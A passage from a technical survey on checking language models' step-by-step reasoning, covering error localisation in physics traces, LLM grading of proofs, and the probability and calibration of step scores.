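Even with the certified answer, the verifiers identified the first wrong step in well under half of the faulty traces. They missed fewer faulty traces altogether (17%, versus 38% without the answer), but more of their flags came after the first error (35% versus 21%). This could be because they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, though the experiment can't establish that they did. Doubtful labels account for some of the failures. On 19 traces where the physicists, the labelling models and the final adjudication all chose the same step, exact localisation was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it.

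Verifiers did slightly worse when they checked one step at a time than when they read the whole trace. For each step, they saw the question and the solution up to the current step, and decided whether that step introduced an error. They missed 42% of the faulty traces this way, compared with 38% when they read the whole trace, and localisation fell from 0.261 to 0.196.

Part of the reason is that a single flagged step was enough to reject the whole trace, so false alarms added up. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of sound ten-step traces. The experiment's condition mostly hurt weaker verifiers. Fable 5 still passed 97% of the clean traces, but DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 18%. The condition also hid the conclusion and any later steps that might have clarified an earlier one, and Yeadon and colleagues don't claim to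 separate these effects. Still, a verifier that has to stop a model before it acts will be in much the same position, because it won't have a finished answer to look at yet.

### How serious were the hidden errors?

Of the 154 traces that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contain an error. That seems high for three leading models, so the errors themselves are worth examining.

In eight of the traces, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model corrected it before the conclusion. In one, the model first gave a matrix's rank as one, calculated several steps later that it was d, and continued correctly. Seven traces contained a false side remark that the answer didn't depend on. Another seven had a calculation or algebra error that didn't change the answer. In one of these, the same wrong factor appeared in two sums and cancelled out, as the two sign errors did in the fraction problem.

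Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls and answered "down". The frequency falls too, for a different reason, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many of a set of calculated values lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

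Someone who only cares whether a real argument supports the answer would therefore worry about 2 of the 154 right answers, or 1.3%. The other 22 are still useful for testing whether a verifier checks the working, but missing those errors is less alarming, since a reader loses very little by overlooking a withdrawn remark about a matrix. The two serious errors were also among the easier ones to catch, with an average recall of 0.875 without the reference answer, but two traces are too few to support a comparison.

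### Why the reported rates differ so much

Other studies report much higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined ten models' reasoning about supplied text, using logic questions from exams and questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. It calls a step unfaithful if it makes a claim that the text neither supports nor implies. Whether the steps reflect the model's own computation is a separate question. Annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 traces, and 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

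That figure is a share of the faulty traces, not of the right answers. The corresponding share in the physics experiment is 24 out of 107, or 22%. Pham and colleagues made the benchmark difficult by choosing traces on which three model judges had disagreed, so their figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use. Their definition can also count true statements as unfaithful. If a model remembers where a film director was born, and the passages don't mention it, the step is unfaithful even though it may lead to the right answer. In a physics problem, recalling a fact this way would usually be acceptable.

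*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) relies more on programs than on judges. Each of its 150 code templates generates engineering problems and calculates every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. A program also recalculates the arithmetic it can read in a model's response and flags any printed result that doesn't match, after rounding, the value calculated from the printed inputs. Across eleven models, between 0.6% and 23.2% of responses with correct final answers had at least one flag. A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flags and upheld 171.

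These differences don't show up in the final answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.988 and 0.987 on final answers, but the program flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Some of the variation depends on how much arithmetic a model shows, because a model that shows fewer calculations has fewer chances to make a visible error. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest flag rate, showed about ten readable calculations per response, while several others showed about three.

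The arithmetic check also misses many flawed steps. In a separate set of responses that experts had labelled step by step, the check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps inside right answers. Gull and colleagues then inserted 60 misstated rules into reasoning with correct final answers. The program's checks flagged none of them, and four language-model judges identified at most about a third. A flag rate of 0.6% is therefore far from proof that the other 99.4% of right answers have sound derivations.

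Mang and colleagues also tested larger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The larger models had high rates of flawed reasoning, but the researchers had chosen these questions because they exposed that weakness in the small model.

| Study | What counts as a flaw | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement, even if later withdrawn | 16% | Right answers to hard physics questions |
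| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% | The same right answers |
| Gull and colleagues | A displayed calculation that doesn't work out | 0.6% to 23.2% | Each model's right answers to engineering problems |
| Mang and colleagues | Any of six kinds of unsound reasoning | 14% (GPT-5) to 48% (o4-mini) | Solutions to questions picked for such failures |
| Pham and colleagues | A claim that the supplied text doesn't support | 49.5% | Traces with a flaw that reached the right answer |

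The task also affects the rates. Yeadon and colleagues excluded questions with a fixed list of answers, to reduce lucky guesses, and questions that only required recalling a fact. We should expect more right answers without a proper argument when a guess has a decent chance of success, as in a multiple-choice exam. The rates also depend on whether self-corrected slips count as errors. These slips account for up to a third of the 24 hidden errors in the physics traces, and any scheme that labels each step separately will tend to include them. So a claim that some percentage of right answers rest on bad reasoning means little without a definition of bad reasoning.

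### What is right in a wrong answer

A step-level check can also find sound work behind a wrong answer. Gull and colleagues measured what share of the reference solution's intermediate quantities appeared in each response. For the four lowest-scoring models, responses with wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of these quantities, while coincidence would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these responses contained every intermediate quantity and failed only at the end.

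Three experts then read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation errors. Engineering mistakes, such as using the wrong formula, were less common on easy problems than on harder ones. This distinction is important when deciding whether a model needs a calculator or a better grasp of thermodynamics.

However, this measure gives credit for following the reference route, so a model that takes a valid shortcut loses credit for the intermediate quantities it doesn't state.

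### Grading whole proofs

Many mathematical problems require a proof, so there is no final answer to check. The verifier has to assess the argument itself, and it usually gives the whole proof a single grade.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 model-written proofs of competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7, then compared six language models' grades with the experts'. OpenAI's o3 graded best. When it had a reference proof and a marking scheme, its grades were off by 0.96 points on average, and 76.5% were within one point of the expert's. When it had only the problem and the proof, its grades were off by 1.68 points on average, and 49.5% were within one point. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

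Without the reference material, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. The error was largest for proofs in the 0 to 2 range, which it scored 1.7 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader with no reference can't easily tell how far a failed proof has got. Their figures may overstate the accuracy of the better-informed graders, because those graders had the same marking scheme as the human experts. When the researchers substituted a different scheme, o3's accuracy fell.

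Even the best version of the grader made mistakes. A proof often begins with a *reduction*, which replaces the problem with a simpler one whose solution is supposed to settle the original. If the reduction is broken, the rest of the proof may be correct without solving the original problem, yet the grader often treated broken reductions as minor gaps in justification. It also rewarded proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. When it was too strict, it tended to penalise one flaw twice or deduct marks for leaving trivial details unproved.

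In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the simpler task of passing or failing each proof. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe two common ways verifiers accept a bad proof. A verifier may restate the faulty reasoning in its own words and agree with it, or invent a missing justification and pass the proof as if it had included one.

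One prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation made most models accept almost no bad proofs, but it also made them reject many good ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues think a verifier that concentrates on one step may miss the part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem with that step. This fits the poor results of checking the physics traces one step at a time, although those verifiers couldn't see the later steps at all.

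Verifiers tend to repair the proofs they check, so one prompt instructed the model to fix the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. No single prompt caught every error, so the researchers combined eight prompts in twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Whether such graders are good enough depends partly on what they have to decide. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive open models a reference proof and a marking guide. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. On 1,000 proofs, Grayzel tried accepting only those that all three models passed,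 but humans had failed 14.5% of the accepted proofs. Majority vote accepted 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but it also accepted more of those that humans had failed.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used a harder test and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors, each chosen to lower the score by a certain number of points. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts scored 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 with the reference proof and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Given identical instructions, Kimi K2.5 graded 2.15 points too high on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash graded 0.62 points too low.

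The two results are compatible. Grayzel's judges only had to pass or fail a proof, while the models in Ospanov and colleagues' test had to decide how much to deduct for each error in proofs that were otherwise copied from a correct solution. The second test is also small, with 48 proofs of six problems, but its result is probably more relevant to anyone who uses such a grader to look for one hidden mistake in a polished argument.

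### When the final answer is the better check

When a reliable reference answer exists, outcome checks take little compute, because a program can compare two values without reading the working. Gull and colleagues' program agreed with experts' verdicts on final answers for 93% of responses. Outcome checks are also hard to sway with persuasive writing. A language model may give points to a sophisticated but false proof, but a program that compares x = 5 with a reference answer of 14 will mark it wrong however well the response argues for it.

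Checking the final answer also doesn't require anyone to agree on what a step is. In the physics study, the human and model labels agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of traces, far more often than they agreed on which step was faulty. Comparing the final answer with the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than any of the eight verifiers that worked without the reference. If you are sorting a large batch of solutions to exam-style questions, and an occasional lucky answer does little harm, it would be hard to justify doing more than checking the final answer.

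However, the reference answer has to be right. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 had faulty reference answers. Grading against a faulty answer passes models that reproduce it and fails models that get the physics right. The certificate test suggests that a step-level verifier with access to the same faulty answer would often accept it. Comparing answers also takes some judgement about precision. Gull and colleagues' program marked 126 answers from the five best models wrong, but 38 of those were within 0.2% of the target and failed because the question had prescribed the number of digits.

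When a good reference answer is available, it makes sense to have a program compare the final answer with it, and to have the verifier judge the working before seeing the reference. The verifiers in the physics study located errors best when they had committed to a verdict first. Yeadon and colleagues recommend that evaluations always include a condition in which the verifier doesn't see the reference answer, and that they report results separately for traces that reach the right answer but contain an error.

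Proofs, research questions and most requests from ordinary users have no reference answer, so a verifier has to work without one. Under that condition, Fable 5 did best of the eight verifiers on the physics traces, flagging 73% of the faulty traces and passing 96% of the clean ones.

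## What does a probability attached to a step mean, and how do the steps combine?

Many verifiers give each step a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Researchers use such numbers for three different quantities: the probability that the model writes the step, the probability that the step is correct given what comes before it, and the degree to which the premises entail it. A step can score high on one of these and close to zero on the others.

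### A fluent mistake

Suppose a model correctly copies x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and then writes 5x = 6x − 7. It has multiplied the 3x by 2 but not the 7, so the line should read 5x = 6x − 14. The error gives x = 7, which makes the fraction 7/14, or 1/2, instead of 2/5.

The probability that the model writes this line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. The wrong line differs from the right one only in its last number. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the first six tokens and 0.4 to the final 7 (invented figures), the whole line has a probability of 0.38. That is very high for a line of text. A correct line in unusual wording could easily have a probability below one in a million, because there are so many other ways to write the same thing.

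Any verifier that redoes the multiplication should give the line a near-zero probability of being correct. A weak verifier might still give it 0.6, even though the line is wrong, because this probability reflects the verifier's uncertainty. The degree of entailment is 0, because the line doesn't follow from the equation before it.

| Line | Line before it | Chance of being written | Chance of being true of the question | Entailment |
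|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 7 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | High | Low | 0 |
| "Five numerators make two denominators, so 5x = 6x − 14" | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Low | High | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5x = 9x − 20 | High | Low | 1 |
| x = 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | Low | High | 0 |

The last two rows come from the faulty chain. As with a verdict, the score for x = 5 depends on whether the verifier's task was to check the algebra or the claim itself. A degree of entailment doesn't measure doubt about the facts either. Sarah's running shoes support the claim about her evening run to degree 0.85 even for someone who has just watched her set off. (Some methods score whole chains by entailment, and they need their own treatment.)

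*Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability that a model writes a certain chain with the probability of that chain in real human language. It shows, under its assumptions, that if the prompt contains N worked examples, the two probabilities differ by at most ρᴺ, where ρ is below 1 and depends on how ambiguous the language is. With ρ = 0.5 and four examples, the limit is 0.0625, which is loose for a long chain because its probability is tiny in any case. Despite the word "correct" in the title, the result concerns how closely a model imitates human writing, not whether the reasoning is true. If people often forget to multiply the 7, a perfect imitation of their writing will often contain the same mistake.

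Other researchers deliberately use the first quantity as an easily computed substitute for the second. In *From Tokens to Steps*, Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026) have a small model draft each step and a larger one redo the steps that fail a check. The check combines the lowest token probability in the step with a measure of the model's attention to the question and the accepted steps. They use the lowest probability because an average can stay high even when one token has a low probability. In the wrong line above, the lowest token probability is 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0.87.

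On MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, the method answered 85.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% for the larger model alone and 83.2% when token probability was the only check. A majority vote over several answers from the larger model reached 84.9%, so the method was only slightly more accurate than voting, though it was also designed to save time.

### Adding up the chains a model might write

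The first quantity has a well-developed theory. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat the question Q, the chain of thought T and the answer A as random variables whose values are pieces of text. The model first draws a chain and then draws an answer given that chain, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain that might lead to it:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)

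A *cascade* is a program built from such draws, and it can also call a calculator or another model. The paper mainly proposes a single notation for describing existing methods. In its one experiment, a game of Twenty Questions, a model correctly guessed 29% of the concepts.

Here is the sum for an imaginary model that has only three ways to solve the fraction problem:

| What the model writes | Probability | Answer |
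|---|---|---|
| Cross-multiplies but forgets to multiply the 7 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Cross-multiplies correctly | 0.35 | 14 |
| Tries numerators until one works | 0.25 | 14 |

The most likely single chain ends in 7, but the most likely answer is 14, because the chains that end in 14 have a total probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. A developer who takes only the most likely chain therefore gets the wrong answer.

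A real model can produce too many strings of text for anyone to add up all their probabilities. A common approximation, called *self-consistency*, is to sample many chains and choose the answer that occurs most often. The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's sum. With 40 samples from the imaginary model, we would expect about 24 to end in 14 and 16 to end in 7, but 7 would still occur more often than 14 about 7% of the time. Dohan and colleagues note that the counting is practical because most benchmark answers are only a couple of words long, so identical answers are easy to group.

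Voting finds the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong. If the slip had a probability of 0.6, taking more samples would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

To bring in correctness, Dohan and colleagues add a variable V for each step, which equals 1 if a verifier accepts the step. The probability of a whole solution in which every step passes is then

p(A, T, all V = 1 | Q) = [∏ₜ p(Tₜ | T₁…Tₜ₋₁, Q) · p(Vₜ = 1 | T₁…Tₜ, Q)] · p(A | T, Q)

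The first factor inside the brackets is the chance that the model writes step t, and the second is the chance that the step passes. Suppose the chain with the slip has a probability of 0.1 of passing all the verifier's checks, and each correct chain has a probability of 0.9. The weight of the answer 7 then falls from 0.40 to 0.04, and that of 14 falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 14 a probability of 0.93. A good verifier can also overturn a majority, which more sampling cannot do.

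### Why intermediate steps can improve an estimate

Writing intermediate steps gives the model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why doing so helps. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopaedia pages about countries name their capitals, and pages about cities describe their climates, but few pages about countries describe the capital's climate. The training data therefore links France with Paris, and Paris with an oceanic climate, much more often than it links France with that climate.

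If A is what we know, C is what we want to know, and B is an intermediate fact that carries all of A's influence on C, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Both terms on the right describe pairs that occur together in the training data. The researchers call the advantage of this route over a direct estimate the *reasoning gap*. They prove that this gap exists for an idealised model that has seen only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables. Their training objective also pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. When a pair never occurs together, the training data has no examples to counter this pull, so the direct estimate is a uniform guess. For neighbouring pairs, the estimate is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess, and linking these estimates preserves some of the true relationship.

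Suppose each of three yes-or-no variables after the first matches the one before it with probability 0.9. The third then matches the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the model's estimate for each link is 0.7, halfway between the true 0.9 and a uniform guess of 0.5, going through the middle variable gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This is still a poor estimate, but it is closer to 0.82 than the direct guess of 0.5.

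Prystawski and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial networks of 100 variables, each time leaving out 25 strongly related pairs. Intermediate steps made the estimates for those pairs more accurate only when the training samples consisted of nearby variables. Steps the model generated itself helped about as much as ideal steps. These results support using chains in general, but they don't show that any particular step is trustworthy. The accuracy of a chain is still limited by the accuracy of the model's estimate of each link.

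### From step scores to a score for the solution

Now take the second quantity, correctness, and suppose that a verifier has scored every step. Let Cᵢ be the event that step i is correct. The rules of probability give

P(all n steps correct) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(Cₙ | C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact probability that all the steps are correct, without assuming independence, as long as each factor is the probability that a step is correct *given that all the earlier steps are correct*. If each of ten steps has a factor of 0.95, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599.

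In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) define the score of a solution as this product. Their verifier scores each step given the earlier text, whether or not that text is correct. But they prompt it to judge only the move from the previous step to the next, and their dataset's labels stop at the first error, so every labelled step follows correct ones. Both choices bring the scores close to the factors the formula needs.

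If we only know each step's separate probability pᵢ, we can't calculate the exact result, but we can bound it:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all n steps correct) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The probability that all the steps are correct can't be higher than the probability that the least reliable step is correct. It also can't be lower than one minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities, because the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most that sum. If each of ten steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the probability that all ten are correct is therefore between 0.50 and 0.95.

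The same step scores can correspond to very different numbers of faulty solutions. Suppose a model writes 100 ten-step solutions, and each step is wrong in exactly five of them. If no solution contains more than one error, 50 solutions are faulty. If the same five solutions contain all the errors, perhaps because the model misread the question, only 5 are faulty. If the errors are independent, about 40 are faulty.

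### Product, minimum or average?

A developer who wants to rank solutions has to reduce the step scores to one number. Here are the three usual ways, applied to four invented solutions:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.274 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

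The average is the hardest to defend for checking an argument, because it ranks the last solution above the first even though one of the last solution's steps is probably wrong. The minimum reflects that weak step but not how many other steps could fail. The product reflects both, so it penalises length.

Part of that penalty is justified, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But the number of steps also depends on how someone divides the text. If a step scored 0.95 is split in two, each new step should score about 0.975 to keep the product the same. A verifier that gives every acceptable-looking line 0.95 would lower the product to 0.90, even though the solution is the same. Taking the nth root of the product removes the penalty, but the result is no longer the chance that all n steps are correct.

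The right choice also depends on what the scores mean. Suppose each step uses the one before it, and the verifier estimates the probability that each step is *sound*, where a step that inherits an error counts as unsound. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing a new error, the scores will be 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and so on, down to 0.599 at step 10. The last score already includes the risk of error in every earlier step, so taking the minimum gives the right answer. Multiplying the ten scores would count early errors repeatedly and give 0.06.

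None of these numbers is the probability that the final answer is right, because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, 22% of the flawed physics traces did. If that rate applied to our ten steps at 0.95, the probability of a right answer would be about 0.599 + 0.401 × 0.22 = 0.69.

Purohit and colleagues include a theorem in which reliability is multiplied by a factor below one at each step. If e is the combined error rate of their two signals on a correct step, the lower limit on the chance that all T accepted steps are correct contains the factor (1 − e)ᵀ. This decline is realistic, but the proof is weak because it starts from how often correct steps pass the check rather than how often passing steps are correct.

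### Uncertain premises in a valid argument

Like the steps, the base claims can be uncertain, for example if the model read the fraction problem from a blurred photograph. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, considers someone who knows that an argument is valid and thinks, without being sure, that its premises are true. She asks how far that limits what the person should think about the conclusion.

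A theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams gives the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966. Define the uncertainty U of a claim as the probability that it is false. Then, in any valid argument,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed that sum. If we are 98% sure that we read the denominator correctly and 95% sure about the 2/5, correct algebra gives an answer with an uncertainty of at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

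A conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Take the premises "A or B" and "if A then B", where the second is false only when A is true and B is false. Together they entail B. If the premises have probabilities of 6/7 and 5/7, their uncertainties are 1/7 and 2/7, which add up to 3/7, and B has a probability of exactly 4/7. More generally, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal the sum.

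The guarantee therefore weakens as arguments get longer. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that once the premises' uncertainties add up to 1, the conclusion may have a probability of zero even though every premise is very likely. If each premise has an uncertainty of 0.05, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is 0.50 with ten premises and zero with twenty. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study a related effect, in which additional premises widen the range of probabilities the conclusion can have.

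We can apply the theorem to a chain with doubtful steps by treating each inference as another premise, such as "if 5x = 6x − 14, then x = 14". The argument from the base claims and these conditionals is valid, so the uncertainties add up as before. But Adams and Levine restrict their results to plain factual claims, because the probability of a conditional is plausibly a conditional probability. They note that, in that case, a product of probabilities can bound the conclusion's probability instead of a sum of uncertainties. This agrees with the product rule above, which gives 0.599 for ten steps, while the sum guarantees only 0.50.

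A conclusion's uncertainty has a tighter upper limit when the argument doesn't need all its premises. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats needs all 1,000 reports to be right. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. A refined version of the theorem gives each of those 629 reports a weight of 1/30, because 30 is the size of the smallest set of reports whose removal would break the argument. If each report has an uncertainty of 0.01, the plain sum for the first conclusion is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The weighted sum for the second is 629 × 0.01/30 = 0.21.

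In a model's solution, claims that the conclusion doesn't use have a weight of zero. This is another reason to link each step to its premises, since a doubtful side remark then doesn't lower the guarantee for the answer.

A second derivation of the same answer may add little certainty, because the same misreading could spoil both. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem by algebra and again by trying numerators, and each derivation has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the failures are independent, both derivations fail 1% of the time. Without that assumption, we can guarantee only that the answer's uncertainty is at most 10%. Adams and Levine classify independence as an inductive assumption, and they call arguments that implicitly rely on it "deceptively deductive".

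### Are the scores calibrated?

This arithmetic assumes that steps scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. Researchers test this by comparing scores with labels. The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, they sort the steps by score into bins, often ten of equal width, and calculate the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of steps that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of steps in each bin. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower values are better for both measures.

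A low ECE isn't enough to make a verifier useful. In the data that Ye and colleagues used, 11.2% of steps contain an error, so a program that gave every step a score of 0.888 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell bad steps from good ones. Researchers therefore also measure ranking with the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

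Ye and colleagues tested whether a verifier's uncertainty can be used to identify its unreliable verdicts. Qwen2-Math-72B, a mathematical language model, wrote ten critiques of each of 1,152 steps, each ending in a verdict. The researchers measured how much the verdicts disagreed, taking account of the probability the model gave each one. This measure separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.680. Asking the model how likely its verdict was to be true did worse than guessing, at 0.329. AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show whether verdicts given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The verifier was right about 77% of the steps, whereas calling every step correct would have been right about 89% of the time.

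In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration directly on 16,548 steps from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error. They compared a general language model, a PRM and their company's model with a separate output layer for scoring. They then corrected the scores with a two-parameter curve fitted to 100 labelled solutions.

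| Source of the step scores | ECE before correction | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model's token probabilities | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | not given | 0.012 | 0.954 |
| The company's model | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.972 |

The general model's AUROC was 0.940 before the correction as well. It already ranked the steps well, but its numbers were wrong, and a small set of labels was enough to fix most of that. (The company was testing its own product, though the improvement in the general model doesn't depend on that.)

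Even a small remaining error in each step's probability can grow over a long solution. If twenty steps are each correct 95% of the time and a verifier overstates each probability by 0.015, the product of its probabilities will be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

Corrections also don't always carry over to new problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction to their model's scores for final answers on problems of mixed difficulty, then applied it to problems that a small model mostly failed. The average score there was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. On programming tasks, the ECE for answers was 0.142 with the correction fitted on mathematics and 0.090 with one fitted on 100 programming examples.

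Some step scores estimate yet another quantity, the chance that a model continuing from this step will reach the right final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, read PRM scores this way. They had models complete partial solutions many times and compared the share of successes with the PRM's score. They then retrained the PRM's output layer on such data. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on MATH500 and on AIME, a harder school competition:

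| Model continuing the solution | Problems | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |

The original scores were mostly too high. *Positive Brier*, which *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also uses, counts only overestimates. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, it was 0.223 out of a full Brier score of 0.241. Some overestimation is expected, because the PRM has no information about which model will continue the solution, and a weak model can fail from a sound step. A high score could therefore be badly calibrated as a forecast of success but still be correct about the step.

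The last row looks better than it is because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a scorer that always predicts failure would also have an ECE close to zero. Weighting every bin equally, rather than by the number of scores it contains, gives an error of 0.131 after retraining.

Poor calibration matters when a developer uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), rounded up. That is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B. With the original scores, the rule sampled about one solution per problem, and the model got 23% right. With the retrained scores, it used 64% of the maximum of 64 samples, and the model got 46% right, close to the 48% it got when using all 64 every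 time.

Park and colleagues point out that calibration isn't necessary for ranking solutions by a single score, since rescaling all the scores keeps them in the same order. But rescaling the scores of individual steps can change the order of their products. For example, three steps scored 0.9 each have a higher product (0.73) than one step scored 0.7. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.6, the three steps have a product of only 0.51, which is lower than the single step's 0.6.

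Token probabilities seem to become less trustworthy as a chain gets longer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that their expected calibration error (ECE) rises steadily with each step, although this is measured against the correctness of the final answer, not of the step. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, written reasoning made sequence probability less well calibrated in most settings, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement between sampled answers in all sixteen comparisons. One possible reason is that once a chain has settled on x = 7, the answer 7 becomes almost certain, right or wrong, while sampling other chains restores the uncertainty.

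A single score also leaves out how much evidence supports it. If 3 of 4 continuations from one step succeed and 75 of 100 from another do, both steps have a success rate of 0.75, but the first estimate is much less certain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) presents BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution over the success rate instead of one value, so a developer can give less weight to uncertain scores. Using BetaPRM to choose among several solutions from one vision-language model raised accuracy by an average of 3.37 percentage points across four benchmarks.

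## Can a chain's soundness be estimated with a statistical guarantee?

A reader can't tell from a step score of 0.9 how far off it might be. Two methods from 2025 have theorems that bound different kinds of error, though neither theorem shows that a particular chain is sound. You et al. (2025) score every claim in a chain and bound the error that random sampling adds to those scores. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) delete doubtful claims from an answer and bound how often an error remains.

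### Checking each claim against the claims that survive

Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a method from You et al., needs an *entailment model*, which takes a set of premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the premises support the claim. In one version, a language model picks one of seven labels, from "very likely" (1.0) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very unlikely" (0). In another, it answers only yes or no.

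The result depends heavily on which premises the entailment model is given. If it is given all earlier steps, it will tend to accept propagated errors, such as x = 5 in the faulty fraction chain. If it is given only the question, it avoids this problem but has to judge whether each step follows directly from the question, which is hard late in a long derivation.

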